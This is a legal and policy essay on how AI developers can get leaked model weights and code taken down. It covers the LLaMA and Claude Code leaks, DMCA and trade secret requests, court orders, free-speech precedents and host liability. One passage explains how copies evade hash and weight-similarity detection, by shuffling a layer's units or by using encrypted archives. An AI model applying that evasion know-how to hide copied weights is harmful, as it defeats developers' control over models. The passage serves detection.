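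Meta relied on the rule for large networks in 2023. From 24 February, it offered LLaMA, a set of four language models, to researchers who applied and accepted a non-commercial licence. The largest model had 65 billion parameters, or weights. A week later, someone posted a download link on 4chan that used a torrent, a way of sharing files directly between users' computers. One user proposed adding the torrent link to Meta's own GitHub page, according to CyberScoop's *Powerful Meta large language model widely available online*.

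Vice's *Facebook's Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* reported that Meta did not deny the leak, defended its policy of sharing models with researchers and appeared to be filing takedown requests. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, warned users not to upload the weights.

OpSec Online, a contractor for Meta, wrote to GitHub on 20 March. In Meta's *Notice of Claimed Infringement via Email* (2023), OpSec identified the work only by linking to the blog post announcing LLaMA. OpSec reported one repository, included the statement about representative forks, and demanded action against the account holder. References to "streaming" and to permission to "exhibit" the material suggest that OpSec had adapted a template for films. GitHub disabled the repository and its forks, 403 in all, and published the notice the next day.

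The repository held a script that downloaded the weights from elsewhere. GitHub blocks ordinary files larger than 100 megabytes, so it is unlikely to host a large model. Section 512 lets owners complain about links to infringing material as well as the material itself, which probably covers a script that only downloads it. But removing the 403 repositories probably deleted no copies of the weights.

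The torrent kept working. That June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley complained to Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg that LLaMA was available "to anyone, anywhere in the world", according to ETCentric's *Senators Question Meta Platforms About Recent LLaMA Leak*.

### How fast a model can be copied

A model's size in gigabytes is roughly its number of parameters in billions, multiplied by the bits per parameter and divided by eight. For the largest LLaMA model at 16 bits, that is 65 × 16 ÷ 8 = 130 gigabytes, or 1,040 gigabits. Transferring it at one gigabit per second takes 1,040 seconds, about 17 minutes. Quantising the model to four bits cuts both the size and the time to a quarter.

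| Model | Bits per weight | Size | Time at 1 gigabit per second | Time at 100 megabits per second |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 65 billion parameters | 16 | 130 GB | 17 minutes | 2 hours 53 minutes |
| 65 billion parameters | 4 | 32.5 GB | 4 minutes | 43 minutes |
| 1 trillion parameters | 16 | 2,000 GB | 4 hours 27 minutes | 44 hours |
| 1 trillion parameters | 4 | 500 GB | 1 hour 7 minutes | 11 hours |

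These times are for a sender who can upload as fast as the recipient downloads, and they leave out the few per cent that network traffic adds.

If everyone who receives the 130-gigabyte files passes them to one new person at one gigabit per second, the number of holders doubles every 17 minutes. Ten doublings produce 1,024 copies from one in just under three hours, or in about 43 minutes for the four-bit version. The actual spread is slowed because most recipients never share what they download, but torrents speed it up by letting users share the parts they have while still downloading the rest.

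Meta's notice about the script went out 17 days after the 4chan post. In that time, a single one-gigabit connection could have uploaded the full model about 1,400 times. GitHub then took about a day to act, so faster processing by the host would have made little difference.

A notice sent that late mostly makes the files harder to find. It may still be worth sending, since it deters people who would try a link but won't search for a torrent.

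### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March 2026 Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, a program that runs on the user's computer and sends requests to models on Anthropic's servers. The leaked files did not include model weights, so nobody could use them to run Claude itself. But the case is the best recent test of takedown notices against a leak that thousands of people wanted to copy.

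A missing configuration file had let the code into a routine update, according to O'Reilly's *Who Owns the Code Claude Wrote*. The leaked file was 59.8 megabytes and contained 512,000 lines, including unreleased features and the instructions Claude Code gives the models. The security researcher Chaofan Shou noticed it, and users soon copied it to GitHub.

Anthropic sent GitHub a notice, and GitHub disabled about 8,100 repositories, many of which contained no leaked material. PiunikaWeb (2026) describes one fork, owned by a developer known as Theo, that held only a proposed edit to one of Claude Code's "skills". The technology writer Gergely Orosz called the notice DMCA abuse and said it was not legal.

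Anthropic's notice led GitHub to disable legitimate repositories because the one it named belonged to the same fork network as the company's public Claude Code repository, a spokesperson explained, according to Analytics Insight's *Anthropic Counters Massive Code Leak with 8000 Copyright Takedowns*. The public repository did not contain the internal source code, and thousands of people had forked it with Anthropic's permission. GitHub treated their forks as copies of the leak. Anthropic withdrew the complaint for everything except one repository and 96 forks, and GitHub restored the others, which were about 99% of the repositories it had disabled.

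Orosz was probably wrong about the law, at least if Anthropic's account is true, because section 512(f) applies only to knowing misrepresentation. Anthropic could still have avoided the mistake by listing the 96 forks individually, as it had done with its targets the year before. GitHub shows which repository a fork came from, so the list would have taken about an hour to make.

Broad notices are also becoming more common. Jenkins (2026), in *The Claude Code leak that spurred 8,100 DMCA takedown notices*, reports that GitHub processed 2,661 notices in 2025, which affected 47,288 repositories, or about 18 each. The number of affected repositories had risen by half in a year. (The 8,100 in the article's title is the number of repositories; Anthropic's complaint to GitHub was a single notice.)

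A Korean developer, Sigrid Jin, used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to rewrite the core of the program in Python. Mondaq's *AI Code Leak Exposes the Fault Lines of Copyright* reports that the new version was online before GitHub could process the takedown. It received 100,000 stars, GitHub's form of bookmark, in a day. Anthropic's notice covered direct copies in the original language, and the Python version was still available at the end of April.

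A translated program can infringe copyright, but the developer of the original would have to show that it reproduces protected parts of the code and not just its function. Anthropic had a further problem because Claude reportedly wrote about 90% of Claude Code, and copyright requires a human author. Source code is therefore a weaker basis for a notice as developers let AI write more of it. A company that wants to rely on its code should keep records of what its engineers wrote, selected and rearranged.

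A notice to GitHub could not remove every copy. *The Claude Source Code Leak*, by The Innovation Attorney, notes that people also shared the code on decentralised services.

### Hugging Face's procedure

Hugging Face is the more likely place to find weights because it exists to host models. Under its rules, reproduced in ConductAtlas' *DMCA Takedown and Counter-Notification Process*, the rights holder emails a notice with supporting details. Hugging Face checks that the notice meets the legal requirements and isn't abusive, then informs the uploader and disables the content. If the uploader sends a valid counter-notice, the rights holder has 14 US business days to take legal action. The rules set no deadline for Hugging Face's first decision, so a developer with an urgent case should say so at the top of the email and call anyone it knows at the company.

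Hugging Face publishes complaints in its *takedown-notices* collection and may tell the uploader about one in a public message on the repository's page. The "report" button is worse for keeping a leak private because it immediately opens a public discussion, according to Hugging Face's *Moderation*. An employee who writes "these are our stolen weights" there has confirmed the leak before anyone has removed the files.

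Hugging Face's policy invites complaints about "intellectual property rights" in general, not only copyright. A developer can therefore use the same email address to complain that someone has posted its trade secrets, though section 512 gives Hugging Face no incentive to act on the trade secret claim.

### Requests based on secrecy alone

A developer cannot use a DMCA notice to assert a trade secret claim. Section 512 applies only to copyright, and GitHub accepts such notices only for a specific copyrightable work. American law has no equivalent procedure for trade secrets, so the developer has to ask the host to enforce its terms of service.

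A host's terms of service usually give it enough power to remove leaked weights. GitHub bans content that infringes any proprietary right, expressly including trade secrets, and keeps full discretion over what to remove. Hugging Face's *Terms of Service* (2022) forbid content that misappropriates anyone's rights and let the company remove content whenever it has "a concern". But these terms don't oblige the host to act on a developer's request. It doesn't have to reply or meet a deadline, and it keeps its protection under copyright law if it refuses.

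Congress never wrote a notice procedure for trademark owners either. Goodyear (2026) compared how 45 large platforms handle trademark complaints and found that they asked for 39 kinds of information in total. Fewer than half appeared to offer a counter-notice. Trade secret complaints are rarer and harder to check, so a developer should expect platforms' procedures for them to vary at least as much.

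GitHub's separate process for removing private information is poorly suited to leaked weights, because GitHub designed it for things like exposed passwords. The person complaining has to show a specific security risk to themselves or their organisation, and a model that could help strangers attack other people's computers may pose no particular risk to its developer. The complaint must also give the line numbers of the private information, which makes no sense for a file of weights, and GitHub generally won't use the process to remove whole files. If passwords or access keys leaked along with the model, though, the developer should report them through this process at once and also cancel them.

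A good secrecy request gives the host reasons to act that it can check quickly. Matching hashes show that the files are the developer's. A short signed statement can say that the developer never released them and describe how it protected them. If the model is dangerous, the developer should cite the test results that led it to restrict access, because a host that doesn't care about trade secrets may still not want to host a hacking tool. If the developer believes in good faith that it has both copyright and trade secret grounds, it should send the copyright notice and the secrecy request separately, so that a dispute over one doesn't delay the other.

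### Finding altered copies

Hash matching detects only exact copies. Changing one weight out of 65 billion produces a different hash. Saving the same weights in another format or splitting one large file into several also changes the hash, without affecting how the model behaves. An uploader can also hide the contents from the host by putting the files in an encrypted archive and posting the password elsewhere.

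Most altered copies aren't attempts to hide anything. People change models to make them cheaper or better:

- **Compression.** If quantisation permits only values that are 0.1 apart, a weight of 0.31 becomes 0.3 and one of −0.08 becomes −0.1. The model still works, but almost nothing in the new file matches the old one byte for byte.
- **Fine-tuning.** This moves many of the weights slightly. An uploader can also publish only the changes, for others to add to a copy they already have. In 2023 the researchers who built Vicuna, a chatbot based on LLaMA, released it in this form to respect Meta's licence. Such a file contains none of the original weights, so a copyright notice against it would be weaker still.
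- **Merging.** A user averages the weights of two models with the same design. If a weight is 0.31 in one and 0.11 in the other, an equal merge gives 0.21, which appears in neither.

A developer can still recognise many of these copies by comparing their weights with the original's. One common measure, cosine similarity, multiplies each weight in the suspect file by the corresponding weight in the original, adds up the results, and divides by the product of the two sets' magnitudes. Identical weights score 1. Large layers from two models that different companies trained separately score close to 0, because their weights are unrelated. A quantised or lightly fine-tuned copy usually stays near 1. An equal merge with an unrelated model whose weights have a similar magnitude would score about 0.71, but such merges rarely work, so people normally merge models that share an ancestor, and those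 merges tend to score much higher.

Someone who wants to hide a copy can beat the simple version of this test. The units inside a layer have no natural order, so a short program can shuffle them and adjust the connections to match. The model's replies stay the same, but the score falls towards zero. The developer can try to work out the shuffle and reverse it, which takes more skill and computing time. The developer can also test how the model behaves, for example with secret prompts that the original was trained to answer in an unusual way, though heavy fine-tuning may erase those answers.

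The host cannot easily make these comparisons, because it has no copy of the original and the developer has good reason not to provide one. The developer's staff therefore have to find suspect models, download them and run the tests. Searching for the model's name helps at first, because uploaders use it to attract downloads. Once removals begin, more careful uploaders will choose a different name.

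Each altered copy then needs a new notice with its own address, and users can move files to another host when one bans them. In 2025 the image-model site Civitai gave uploaders short notice that it would remove models imitating real people. Users organised on the chat service Discord and moved copies to Hugging Face, where 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* later found them. A developer whose weights have leaked should send notices to all the hosts it knows about at the same time, and say nothing publicly until the hosts have acted.

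## Court orders to remove files, and the free-speech objection

If a host refuses to remove the files or an uploader keeps reposting them, the developer can ask a judge to order their removal. Anyone who disobeys a court order risks fines or jail for contempt, whereas a host that ignores a takedown notice risks only a lawsuit. Getting a court order costs more than sending a notice, though, and a defendant can argue that the First Amendment protects the sharing of weights.

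### Identifying the uploader

A developer that knows only a username can sue "John Doe" and, at the start of the case, ask the judge for permission to send subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence. The developer first subpoenas the host for the account's email address and the IP addresses it connected from, then subpoenas the internet provider for the name of the customer who used those addresses. This process works for trade secret and contract claims, unlike the subpoena that a court clerk issues under copyright law. It usually takes weeks because the provider warns its customer, who can object. If the uploader used a privacy service that keeps no logs, the developer can't trace the connection any further.

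The First Amendment protects anonymous speech, so judges look at the strength of the claim before they let a plaintiff identify an anonymous speaker. In *Arista Records v. Doe 3* (2010), a federal appeals court let record companies identify a file sharer because people who use anonymity to hide copyright infringement get little protection. An uploader who posts only a model would probably get little protection as well. Someone who also criticises the developer has a better chance of staying anonymous.

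Subpoenas work badly against journalists. In *O'Grady v. Superior Court* (2006), Apple subpoenaed a news site's email provider to find out who had leaked its plans for an unreleased audio device to that site and another. A California appeals court blocked the subpoena because federal law does not let private litigants get the contents of emails from a provider, and state law protected the sites' sources. A developer looking for a leaker should start with its own access logs.

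### Restraining orders and preliminary injunctions

A temporary restraining order is the fastest order available. Under Rule 65 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge can grant one without hearing the other side if a sworn statement shows that irreparable harm would occur before the other side could be heard. The developer's lawyer must also explain any failure to notify the defendant. The order lasts up to 14 days, and the judge can extend it by the same period. The developer normally has to put up money to compensate the defendant if the order turns out to be wrong.

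A patent dispute over gun parts produced an order much like the one an AI developer would want after a leak. News2A's *Court Grants Temporary Restraining Order to Rare Breed Triggers Over Patent Infringement* (2026) reports that on 13 January 2026 a federal court in Tennessee granted Rare Breed Triggers a 14-day restraining order against Timothy Hoffman and his company. The order banned sales of the disputed device and required the removal of files offered as free downloads on the site Odysee. Rare Breed knew whom to sue, but the developer of a leaked model often does not.

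A court can grant a preliminary injunction only after giving the defendant a hearing, and the order lasts until the case ends. Under the Supreme Court's decision in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), the plaintiff must show that it is likely to win and likely to suffer irreparable harm without the order, that the balance of hardship favours it, and that the order serves the public interest.

Many requests for court orders fail because the applicant hasn't shown irreparable harm, which means harm that money cannot repair. In December 2025 a federal judge refused to order Fastcase to restore access to its data for Alexi, a legal AI company. LawNext's *Court Denies Alexi's Emergency Motion to Restore Access to Fastcase Data* (2025) explains that a company relying on financial losses must show that they can't be calculated or that they threaten its survival. Music publishers suing Anthropic over training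 data similarly failed because they hadn't shown that damages would be inadequate, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *Injunctive Relief Is Not Yet a Viable Remedy for Copyright Infringement Claims*.

A developer whose weights are still mostly secret has a better argument, because money can't make them secret again once they have spread. But in *Faiveley v. Wabtec* (2009), a federal appeals court distinguished a defendant who will spread a secret from one who will only use it, because money can often compensate for use. An urgent order may therefore be easier to get against a hobbyist who is uploading a model than against a rival company that is quietly running it.

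The danger posed by a leaked model mostly helps the developer meet the public interest part of the test for an injunction. The developer must also show irreparable harm to itself, so it can't rely only on the risk that someone will use the model to attack third parties.

Delay also weakens a request for an emergency order. When xAI sought one against a Minnesota law on "nudify" apps, the judge refused and asked why the company had waited three months to sue, according to Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026). NovelAI's owner would have faced the same question if it had sought an emergency order, because it was still sending notices eight weeks after its leak.

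A court order has to describe what it forbids in reasonable detail, without referring to another document. The publishers' request for an order against Anthropic failed partly because it was too vague. An order about leaked weights should list the files' hashes and also cover quantised, fine-tuned and merged versions. Otherwise the defendant could comply by changing one number in a file, which would change its hash.

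The order should also mention automated systems. According to Faegre Drinker's *Defendants' AI Agent's Actions Expose Them to Sanctions* (2026), the company in *Capconvert v. Brown* got a restraining order that barred a former employee and his new business from using its information or AI tools built with it. They left their AI agents running, and in July 2026 a federal magistrate judge found that this violated the order. The judge rejected the former employee's attempt to separate his own actions from the agents'. The same reasoning should apply to someone who stops uploading a model by hand but leaves a torrent program running.

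### Seizure without warning

The Defend Trade Secrets Act lets a judge send federal officers to seize property without telling its owner first. This could suit a case in which an employee has copied the weights to a drive at home and hasn't yet shared them. Congress worried about companies raiding their competitors, so it made the test strict. The developer must show, among other things, that:

- the target would evade or ignore an ordinary restraining order;
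- the target probably took the secret by improper means, or conspired to, and has it now;
- the target would destroy, move or hide the material if warned;
- the developer has not publicised its request.

The developer must also say what the officers should take and, as far as it can, where it is. Its own staff can't take part in the seizure. The court keeps what the officers seize and holds a hearing within seven days, and the target can claim damages if the seizure was wrongful or excessive.

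Judges rarely grant these seizure orders. In an early example, *Mission Capital v. Romaka* (2016), a New York judge sent marshals to recover client lists from the home of a former employee who had ignored the court's earlier orders. An innocent host is not a proper target because it did not take the secret improperly. Seizure is also useless against copies that the developer doesn't know about.

### Hosts that are not part of the case

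An injunction against an uploader does not automatically bind the host. Under Rule 65(d)(2), it binds the parties, their officers, agents, employees and lawyers, and anyone "in active concert or participation" with them, provided that they know about the order. Lawyers often copy this language into the order. For instance, the preliminary injunction in *Anthropic PBC v. U.S. Department of War* (2026) bound the defendant agencies and anyone acting in concert with them. But including those words does not make a host a participant.

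Courts disagree about how much a host has to do. In *Blockowicz v. Williams* (2010), a family won an injunction against two people who had defamed them on the website Ripoff Report, but the site refused to delete the posts. A federal appeals court in Chicago held that the injunction did not bind the site, because the site had done nothing to help the defendants since the judge issued the order. In *Arista Records v. Tkach* (2015), a New York trial judge ruled against Cloudflare, a company that helps websites deliver their pages. Cloudflare had kept serving a pirate music site after learning of an order against the site's operators, and the judge ruled that this was active participation.

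A site that hosts leaked weights resembles Cloudflare in that its servers handle each new download. But Ripoff Report's servers also handled each new reader's visit, so the decisions are hard to reconcile. A developer would probably prefer to sue in New York.

A court's simplest option is to order the uploader to delete the files, since the uploader still controls the account. If the uploader never appears, the judge can rule by default, and the developer can send the ruling to the host. Many hosts will comply voluntarily. A developer with a copyright claim can also sue the host. Section 512(j) lets a judge order even a host with safe harbour protection to block particular material or close an account. Foreign hosts are harder to reach, and the developer may need an order from a local court.

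### The free-speech precedents

The First Amendment limits court orders as well as laws, even when a private company asks for the order. An order that forbids speech in advance is a prior restraint, which judges presume is unconstitutional. Judges apply a more lenient test, intermediate scrutiny, to rules that restrict speech for reasons unrelated to its message. Such a rule must serve an important interest without burdening much more speech than necessary. Rules aimed at the message get strict scrutiny, which requires a compelling interest and a narrowly drawn rule.

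The closest trade secret precedent began in October 1999, when DeCSS, a program that broke the encryption on DVDs, appeared online. The DVD Copy Control Association (DVD CCA), which licensed the encryption, sent notices, but many websites refused to remove the program. In December, DVD CCA sued every website operator it could identify. By then at least 118 websites in 11 American states and 11 countries had posted DeCSS or linked to it, according to Quimbee's *DVD Copy Control Association, Inc. v. Bunner*.

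Andrew Bunner, who ran one of the sites, had taken no part in cracking the encryption. According to IP Litigator (2004), the trial court found that he got the code from a third party and knew, or had reason to know, that someone had reverse engineered it in breach of a licence. The judge ordered him to remove the code, but an appeals court reversed the order as a prior restraint.

In *DVD Copy Control v. Bunner* (2003), the California Supreme Court sided with the DVD industry. It held that the order was aimed at protecting property, not at Bunner's message, and that such technical information added nothing to public debate. But the court only assumed that DeCSS still contained a trade secret, and it sent the case back to the appeals court to check that assumption.

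DVD CCA then dropped its lawsuit and asked the appeals court to dismiss the appeal as pointless, but Bunner objected and the court went ahead, as the Berkeley law journal note *DVD Copy Control Ass'n v. Bunner* describes. In *DVD Copy Control Assn., Inc. v. Bunner* (2004), the California Court of Appeal found too little evidence that the secret had survived until DVD CCA asked for the injunction, even though DVD CCA had gone to court within about three months. DWW's *California Appellate Court Rules DeCSS Ban Unlawful* explains that rapid republication had destroyed the secret. Without a secret to protect, the order was an unlawful restraint on speech.

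Film studios had more success against the same program, DeCSS, in *Universal v. Corley* (2001). Eric Corley published the hacker magazine *2600*, whose website posted DeCSS and linked to other copies. The studios didn't need a trade secret because they relied on a part of the DMCA that bans tools for breaking copy protection. A federal appeals court in New York accepted that code can be speech but upheld an order against both the posting and the links, because the order targeted what the program did. The trial judge had limited the ban on links to people who knew the linked site had the unlawful program and linked to it in order to spread the program.

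In *Bartnicki v. Vopper* (2001), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment protected a radio host who had broadcast an illegally recorded phone call. An unknown person had recorded two teachers' union officials discussing pay negotiations, and the host, Frederick Vopper, received the tape from someone else. The Court protected him because he had no part in the recording and the call concerned a public issue. It expressly left open whether the same would apply to trade secrets.

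A Michigan judge went further in *Ford v. Lane* (1999). Robert Lane, a student, ran a website about Ford and published confidential company documents that he had received from anonymous sources, including some about quality problems with a car. The judge thought Ford could probably show that Lane had broken trade secret law, but refused to ban publication, reasoning that commercial secrecy did not justify a prior restraint on someone who owed Ford no duty of confidence. This is hard to reconcile with the California ruling in 2003. Defendants can cite the decision, but other courts don't have to follow it because it came from a trial judge.

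The government can also ask for an order on national security grounds. In the Pentagon Papers case of 1971, it failed to stop newspapers from publishing a secret history of the Vietnam War. The test from that case requires "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

*United States v. Progressive* (1979) is a rare case where the government met the test. A federal judge in Wisconsin barred *The Progressive*, a magazine, from publishing an article explaining how a hydrogen bomb works. *Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) recounts that another newspaper then printed a letter with much of the same material, and the government dropped the case before a higher court could rule. The injunction had lasted about six months. Spreading that secret required someone to understand it and write it down, whereas a person can copy a model in minutes without understanding it.

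### The gun files

The litigation over 3D-printed guns is the best guide to what happens when a government tries to remove a dangerous file from the internet. On 5 May 2013, Cody Wilson, the founder of Defense Distributed, posted the designs for a plastic pistol called the Liberator. Three days later, the State Department demanded their removal under its arms export rules. Wilson complied, but more than 100,000 people had already downloaded the files, according to *The Right to Code and Share Arms* (Blackman, 2020). Blackman is one of the company's lawyers, so the article is partisan, but its chronology is useful.

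Defense Distributed sued in 2015. The trial judge refused to suspend the government's restrictions, and a federal appeals court agreed. It said the risk to national security outweighed a temporary loss of speech, and it declined to decide whether the company was likely to win. Judge Edith Jones dissented, arguing that the restriction covered far too much lawful, unclassified information to survive strict scrutiny.

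In 2018 the government settled and agreed to let the company publish the files. About two dozen states and several gun control groups went to court to stop it. Blackman argued against four emergency motions in four courts over five days and won the first three. The fourth court blocked the settlement, but by then people had downloaded the files thousands more times. The files were still easy to find in 2020. The Commerce Department has since adopted its own export rule for such files.

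New Jersey also made it a crime to give printable gun files to unlicensed people in the state. Defense Distributed challenged the law and lost in February 2026. In *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey*, the Third Circuit held that the First Amendment does not cover purely functional code. Judges have to look at the type of code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, for what purpose, and what the code communicates, if anything. The company had listed its file types without explaining what they expressed, and had turned down a chance to add details. The court therefore dismissed the case without deciding whether the gun files were speech.

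Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) reported that the ruling had improved technology companies' chances of winning protection for their code. That is true of companies that write code for people to read, but the ruling is much less encouraging for anyone who wants to share model weights.

Defense Distributed (2026) has asked the Supreme Court to decide whether the First Amendment covers communicative code "without more". The docket for *Defense Distributed v. Davenport* (U.S. Supreme Court, 2026) shows that New Jersey filed its opposition on 25 November, and the Court does not appear to have decided by early December whether to take the case. Until it rules, the Third Circuit's test binds federal courts only in Pennsylvania, New Jersey, Delaware and the Virgin Islands. GitHub, based in California, and Hugging Face, based in New York, are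 both outside that circuit.

### Are weights speech?

No appeals court has ruled on whether the First Amendment protects model weights, so the debate so far is among scholars. Rozenshtein (2024), in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, argues that weights mainly instruct a machine. Courts protected source code in the 1990s because programmers use it to explain ideas to each other. A programmer can read the source code of a small model in a few minutes, but even an expert looking at its weights sees only a list of numbers.

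Rozenshtein argues that weights don't count as speech just because people can learn from studying them. He borrows the law professor Orin Kerr's example of a new padlock. Handing someone the padlock may be the best way to explain it, but that doesn't make the padlock speech. Rozenshtein allows two exceptions. A ban on sharing weights might violate the rights of people who need them to use a model, much as a ban on selling video games would violate players' rights. Someone might also publish weights as a protest, for example against AI regulation. The First Amendment would then apply, but the government could still win under intermediate scrutiny.

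Paradis (2024), in *Regulations Targeting Large Language Models Warrant Strict Scrutiny Under the First Amendment*, replies that weights are data, not instructions, because the instructions are in the separate program that runs the model. Paradis argues that a language model's weights encode a huge collection of human speech, which the developer uses editorial judgment to choose. For example, a model trained only on Fox News transcripts would answer differently from one trained on MSNBC. Paradis also argues that it doesn't matter that people can't read weights directly, since they can't read the pits on a CD either.

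The CD comparison defeats the simple argument that unreadable numbers can't be speech. But a CD player reproduces the song that musicians recorded, while a model produces replies that its developer never wrote and often didn't expect. Paradis concedes that language models generally don't convey particular ideas the way a sentence does. He is more persuasive about laws that dictate which views a model may express, but a rule against sharing stolen weights applies whatever views the model expresses.

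Mark and Scher take a position between the two, closer to Rozenshtein's. They think the First Amendment probably protects training and inference algorithms, which engineers write and discuss, but not the weights. Even if it did protect weights, they argue, the government could require a licence before release, provided that the law set clear standards, required quick decisions, allowed appeals to a court and made the government justify any refusal. An outright ban on publishing AI research would have to meet the Pentagon Papers test. In 2025 they doubted that the government had the evidence to meet it, because AI had not yet shown destructive power comparable to a bomb's. Test results for a particular leaked model would be stronger evidence than a general forecast.

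Rozenshtein's conclusion seems right for weights posted so that others can run them. The Third Circuit's questions also support it, because people normally load weights into a program rather than read them.

The answer matters more to governments than to developers. Paradis accepts that trade secret and intellectual property law would still apply to language models, so even if he is right, a developer could sue a thief. But a developer that has claimed copyright in its weights as creative expression would struggle to argue that they are only machine instructions.

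### The thief, the uploader and the journalist

**The thief** has almost no free-speech defence. *Bartnicki* protected a man who received a tape but not the person who recorded it. The California Supreme Court allowed an order against Bunner, who had reposted the code, so an order against the person who stole it should be easier to get. Lane won partly because he owed Ford no duty, but an employee or licensed tester who signed a confidentiality agreement does owe one. The *Progressive* and gun file cases concerned people who had not stolen anything. Even if weights are speech, *Corley* would support an order aimed at what the weights do. The thief's best precedent is the second *Bunner* ruling, since a judge may see no point in an injunction once the files have spread widely, but the judge could still award damages.

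An uploader who took no part in the theft has a real argument against a removal order, but its success may depend on timing. While the weights are still largely secret, the 2003 *Bunner* ruling supports an order against anyone who knew or should have known where they came from. After thousands of downloads, the 2004 *Bunner* ruling weighs against one.

The uploader would cite *Bartnicki* and *Ford*, but the public learned something about a labour dispute or a car from the material in those cases. Readers can learn very little from a file of weights. They could learn more from internal emails showing that the developer had hidden a failed safety test, so a developer should not ask for one order covering both the weights and such emails. If the uploader says the posting was a protest, even Rozenshtein would apply the First Amendment, though a narrow order would probably survive.

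If the government instead requested an order because the model is dangerous, the uploader would first have to show, under the Third Circuit's approach, that posting the weights expressed something. If the uploader showed this, or if the court agreed with Paradis, the government might need evidence as strong as in *Progressive*. It would also have to explain what the order could achieve, given what happened to the Liberator files.

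**A journalist or researcher who links to the files** is the hardest to restrain. An article is speech whether or not model weights are, so the dispute about weights hardly matters here. *Bartnicki* and *Ford* both favour a reporter who received information about a leak without helping to cause it, and reporting that a model has leaked does far less harm than the judge feared in *Progressive*.

Linking to the leaked files is less safe. The trial judge in *Bunner* refused to ban links to DeCSS because such an order would be too broad, but the courts in *Corley* upheld a ban on linking to the same program. *Corley* rested on a copy-protection statute that may not apply to leaked weights, but it is still sensible to consider, as the courts did there, whether the person linking is trying to spread the material. A reporter who links to a discussion of the leak is not, while someone who posts a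 working torrent link with instructions for running the model probably is. A researcher can publish test results from a leaked model without telling readers where to get it. If a news story includes a link, the developer would do better to ask the editor to remove it than to sue, since a lawsuit would bring the link more readers.

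## When a hosting platform is itself liable

A developer usually wants a host to remove the leaked files and would rather not sue. The host is more likely to remove them if refusing could cost it money. How much depends on which law applies and what the host knew. In the United States, a host that ignores a credible notice about stolen weights risks less than most people would expect, while EU law gives it more reason to act.

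A host's legal risk comes mostly from copyright and trade secret law. Export rules can also apply if it stores controlled files, and in rare cases its managers can be personally liable.

### Before the host knows

To qualify for the safe harbour in section 512(c), the protection from damages that gives takedown notices their force, a host must have registered an agent to receive notices and must also meet these conditions:

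- It does not know that specific material infringes and is not aware of facts that make this obvious, or it removes the material promptly once it finds out.
- It removes material promptly after a valid notice.
- It gets no financial benefit directly from infringement that it has the right and ability to control.
- It has a policy of closing repeat infringers' accounts in appropriate circumstances, and reasonably carries it out.

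Courts have read these conditions in hosts' favour, as the law professor Tyler Ochoa explains in *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law*. A host that knows only in general that its users upload pirated material keeps its protection until it learns about particular files, and it doesn't have to look for them. The power to delete a file doesn't count as the "right and ability to control" infringement, because otherwise every host that complied with notices would fail the test.

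Even a suspicious name may not make infringement obvious. In *Perfect 10 v. CCBill* (2007), a federal appeals court held that the names illegal.net and stolencelebritypics.com did not prove that a company serving those sites knew about infringement, since a site might call its pictures stolen just to attract visitors. A court might treat a repository called "leaked weights" the same way, especially as no court has decided whether copyright protects weights. But a court can treat a host as if it knew when it deliberately avoids finding out, for example if an employee suspects that a repository is stolen and tells colleagues not to open it.

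A host can be vicariously liable for copyright infringement it didn't know about if it profits directly from the infringement and declines to use its right to stop it. The Congressional Research Service's *Supreme Court Limits Secondary Copyright Liability for Internet Service Providers* (2026) gives the example of a venue owner where musicians perform songs without permission. A federal appeals court rejected a vicarious claim against the internet provider Cox because its customers paid the same monthly fee whatever they did online.

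A host that lets people download models for free has a similar but weaker defence. One expert quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Cox's Supreme Court Win Damaging—Not Fatal—to Copyright Owners* would still warn sites that host other people's works about vicarious liability, because the works may draw users and hold their attention. A famous leaked model would certainly draw users. The risk is greater if the host also rents out machines to run the model, because it then earns money from each use.

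Trade secret law doesn't make an unwitting host liable, but a host can be liable without actual knowledge if it had "reason to know." Hugging Face's chief executive publicly warned about LLaMA in 2023, for example, so the company would have struggled afterwards to claim that it had no reason to suspect a repository with that name.

### After a credible notice: copyright

A host that ignores a valid notice loses the safe harbour for the files in question. Losing it doesn't make the host liable, because the safe harbour is only a defence. The developer still has to prove that the host is legally responsible for what its users did, which the Supreme Court made much harder in March 2026.

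The case concerned Cox, which has about six million subscribers. Over roughly two years, a company working for Sony and other music copyright owners sent Cox 163,148 notices about connections used to share songs illegally. Cox warned and suspended subscribers, and said this had ended 98% of the infringement identified. But it closed only 32 accounts for infringement, while cutting off hundreds of thousands of subscribers for not paying their bills. An earlier court had denied it the safe harbour because it lacked a reasonable policy on repeat infringers. A jury awarded the copyright owners $1 billion for 10,017 works, or about $100,000 each.

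In the U.S. Supreme Court's *Cox Communications, Inc. v. Sony Music Entertainment* (2026), all nine justices agreed that Cox was not liable for contributing to its subscribers' infringement. Justice Clarence Thomas, writing for seven of them, held that a service provider is liable on this ground only if it intended people to use its service to infringe. A copyright owner can prove that intent in two ways:

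- **Inducement.** The provider actively encouraged infringement. The file-sharing company Grokster did this by promoting its software as a way to get copyrighted works.
- **A service tailored to infringement.** The service has no substantial or commercially significant lawful use. Sony's Betamax video recorder escaped liability in 1984 because people could lawfully use it to record a programme and watch it later.

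Cox had done neither. The majority said that a provider was not liable merely for knowing about infringement and taking "insufficient action to prevent it". Sony had objected that this would leave the safe harbour with nothing to protect providers from. Thomas answered that Congress had created a defence in the safe harbour without imposing any liability.

On a literal reading, Hugging Face could ignore a notice about leaked weights without being liable for contributing to the infringement. People use it to share very many lawful models, and its terms prohibit infringement. A site that existed to collect leaked models, or that advertised them, would probably be liable.

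There is a good argument that a host deserves less protection than Cox got. An internet provider learns from a notice only which connection someone used. Justice Sonia Sotomayor, joined by Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson, thought Cox should win because it couldn't tell whether the infringer was the subscriber, a relative or a neighbour with the Wi-Fi password. She would have left open liability for aiding and abetting, where a court can sometimes infer intent from a defendant's knowledge that a particular wrong is practically certain to follow. A host that receives a good notice knows which file and account are involved and that people are still downloading the file. Under Sotomayor's approach it might well be liable, but only two justices took that approach.

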